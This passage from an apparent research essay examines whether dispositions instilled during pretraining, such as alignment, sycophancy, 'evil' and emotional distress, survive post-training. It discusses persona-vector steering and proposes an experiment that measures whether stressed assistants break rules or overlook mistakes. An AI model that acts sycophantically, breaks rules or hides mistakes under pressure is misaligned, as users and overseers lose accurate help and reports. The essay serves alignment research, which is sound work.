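Another experiment gives good evidence that some of the assistant's behaviour came from pretraining. The reflections cite numbered articles from the written principles. For each of five articles, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited it, then used prompts that would normally elicit it. The model without reflections never cited the removed article, while the model with reflections cited it at 21 per cent of its usual rate on average and cited four of the five at least sometimes. Post-training evidently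 led the assistant to use material it had seen only in pretraining.

The lead also survived later training on 60,000 chemistry examples, although every model became less aligned. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples recovered most of the lost alignment. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that earlier interventions produced more robust models, according to Minder and colleagues. These studies are evidence that some pretraining effects persist, which prediction requires, but they don't show that a particular base-model measure can detect those effects.

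A pilot with small models could wrongly suggest that an intervention has no lasting effect. In a 1.7-billion-parameter version trained on a fifth as much text, the reflections improved the finished assistant's AI Risk score by only 2.2 points, compared with 18.2 in the larger model. The researchers trained each version only once, so part of this difference could be chance.

### Directions that survive post-training

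Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied whether directions survive, rather than scores. They followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through the training of OLMo-3 7B. At each of 17 checkpoints, they described a character called Alex as having either the trait or its opposite, and had the model continue the text. A judge model discarded continuations that were incoherent or out of character. The persona vector for a trait is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of continuation, and it works much like an emotion vector.

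The researchers could extract usable vectors as early as 0.22 per cent of the way through pretraining. They may not have been able to detect earlier ones, because the method requires a model that can already write coherent text. When they added these early vectors to the activations of the finished assistant, its answers to neutral prompts showed more of the trait. Vectors from later checkpoints generally had a stronger effect. The earliest vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the one from the end of pretraining, so the direction had changed considerably but was still recognisable.

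Supervised fine-tuning made the assistant harder to steer towards impoliteness, but not towards evil or sycophancy. Steering towards those two traits became less effective after preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning added little further resistance. A developer who wants to know which stage of post-training changes a disposition should therefore test the model after each one, since testing only the final assistant would not show this.

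The results held only partly for a second model, Apertus-8B. Its finished assistant was generally easier to steer, but "evil" vectors taken from checkpoints earlier than 13 trillion tokens into pretraining had almost no effect on it.

None of the four traits is an emotion, though an impolite speaker may well sound angry. More importantly, steering shows how a model responds when researchers push it in some direction, not how it behaves without steering. In one set of tests on OLMo-3, unsteered text scored an average of 1.6 out of 100 for evil, and the usual vector raised that by about 13 points. Two models could respond equally to the vector and still have different scores without it. Even within pretraining, the strength of steering did not closely follow how often the model succeeded in portraying the trait when asked. Similarly, in Berg and Kaiser's valence experiment, the direction barely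 changed during post-training while its effect on choices grew.

### Selecting a character or setting the tone

Moskvoretskii and colleagues interpret their results as support for the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. On this view, pretraining teaches a language model to portray many characters, and post-training selects one of them, or a blend, as the usual speaker and refines it. A change to the pretraining text would affect the model's later behaviour to the extent that it altered the character that post-training selects.

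Alternatively, post-training may set the assistant's emotional tone. If the people or models rating answers score lively ones higher, preference optimisation may make the assistant sound enthusiastic whatever its base model was like.

The distinction matters for measurement. Suppose the assistant frame can lead a base model to write as three kinds of character, and adding composed stories to the training data changes only one of them.

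| Character | Share of base continuations | Distress rate, original data | Distress rate, composed stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older chatbot | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Patient adviser | 5% | 20% | 4% |
| Flustered helper | 15% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | – | 11.0% | 10.2% |

The base models differ by less than a point on average, but post-training could widen that difference or remove it. If post-training makes the adviser speak 90 per cent of the time and the older chatbot the rest, the assistants' distress rates become 18.5 and 4.1 per cent, a gap of more than 14 points. If it instead teaches every character to become distressed 6 per cent of the time, both assistants have a rate of 6 per cent and the effect of the stories disappears.

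The missing constitution articles are the strongest evidence here that post-training can draw on a character learned earlier. Early persona vectors also fit this view, but they would work equally well if the assistant combined old traits into a new character. By contrast, the base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo were similarly prone to distress, but their assistant versions were not. Post-training also seems to have changed the general tone of Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations.

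Neither of those observations refutes the selection view, because different post-training recipes may have selected different characters. But this flexibility is also a weakness, because it lets the view explain almost any assistant after the fact. To make a prediction, researchers have to say in advance which character a recipe will select and measure that character in the base model.

The two processes could also work together. Post-training might select the character of a patient adviser that the model learned from books and then make it more cheerful than any adviser in those books. This seems the most plausible account on present evidence, but how much each process contributes to emotional dispositions is unknown.

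### An experiment for emotional dispositions

Answering the question for emotion requires varying the base data and the post-training recipe in the same experiment. If b labels the base model and p the recipe, the assistant's score is

y(b, p) = μ + base_b + recipe_p + (base × recipe)_bp + error

A large base term means differences between base models carry over under every recipe. A large recipe term means post-training sets much of the disposition. A large interaction means the effect of the training data depends on the recipe, as Minder and colleagues found.

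A study would need about 20 base models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6 between base and assistant scores. Ten would be enough if the true correlation were 0.8. Branching the models from one pretraining checkpoint takes less compute than pretraining each from scratch.

| Documents added in midtraining | Models |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Unrelated documents | 4 |
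| People and AI systems staying composed, 0.3 per cent of tokens | 3 |
| The same, 1 per cent of tokens | 3 |
| People and AI systems losing their composure | 3 |
| People and AI systems panicking and then recovering | 3 |

Models in the same row would have different seeds. Midtraining would cost roughly $3,000 per model, or $60,000 for all 20, judging by its share of the tokens in Tice and colleagues' recipe. At least four models should also be trained from scratch, two with composed documents throughout and two with unrelated ones, because late interventions looked misleadingly strong in the misalignment study. That would add about $140,000.

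The documents should include short articles and case reports as well as stories. Tice and colleagues found that two collections of fiction about well-behaved AI characters improved base models much less than dense documents about specific scenarios did. The fiction was also less similar to the test questions, so its form may not have been the cause. But if the added text hardly changes the base models' scores, there will be little difference between them to look for in the assistants.

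Every base model would then receive three kinds of post-training.

- The ordinary recipe uses standard conversations and preference pairs.
- The matching recipe uses the same requests, with answers in the voice of the composed characters.
- The expressive recipe uses the same requests, with answers that show a good deal of enthusiasm and frustration.

The researchers should test each model after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference optimisation. Some of the models should also go through reinforcement learning, which neither Tice and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues included. Repeating post-training with a second seed for a few base models would show how much of the error comes from post-training.

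The base measurements would be the starting, continuing and recovering scores from the stress test, the response of the "desperate" vector, and scores on a balanced neuroticism questionnaire. Each would use the assistant frame, any special marker from the training documents, and a human speaker for comparison. The main outcome should be the finished assistant's behaviour over a long conversation with repeated rejection, including whether it breaks rules or overlooks mistakes. The conversation should use situations that are not in the base tests, because two tests that share questions can correlate just from a model's habitual way of answering them.

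The analysis should report the correlation and slope separately for each recipe, then check whether the base score still predicts the assistant's score among models from the same row. Those models have the same kind of training data, so any successful prediction must come from the measurement itself. Another useful test is to leave out one row, fit the slope to the others and predict the scores of the omitted assistants. The predictions should be more accurate than guessing the average score for all of them.

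| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Base scores predict the assistants under all three recipes | Pretraining and midtraining set much of the disposition, and base tests can help choose the data. |
| Base scores predict well only under the matching recipe | Post-training selects a learned character, so developers need to design the two stages together. |
| Assistants with the same recipe score alike, whatever their base model | Post-training sets the tone, and base tests are of little use for predicting it. |
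| Base scores are alike but the assistants differ according to their data | The data had a lasting effect that the base tests missed, perhaps because they addressed the wrong speaker. |

If the last pattern appeared, developers could give every base model the same short supervised fine-tuning before testing it. The test would no longer measure the base model alone, but it might reveal, with far less compute, the kind of difference that Minder and colleagues found only after full post-training.

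A first experiment could run the emotional stress tests on all eleven base models that Tice and colleagues have released, and on their assistants, without any new training. Nobody varied the emotional text in those models' training data, so their scores may be too similar to give a clear correlation, but the results would show how much spread a larger experiment needs to create.
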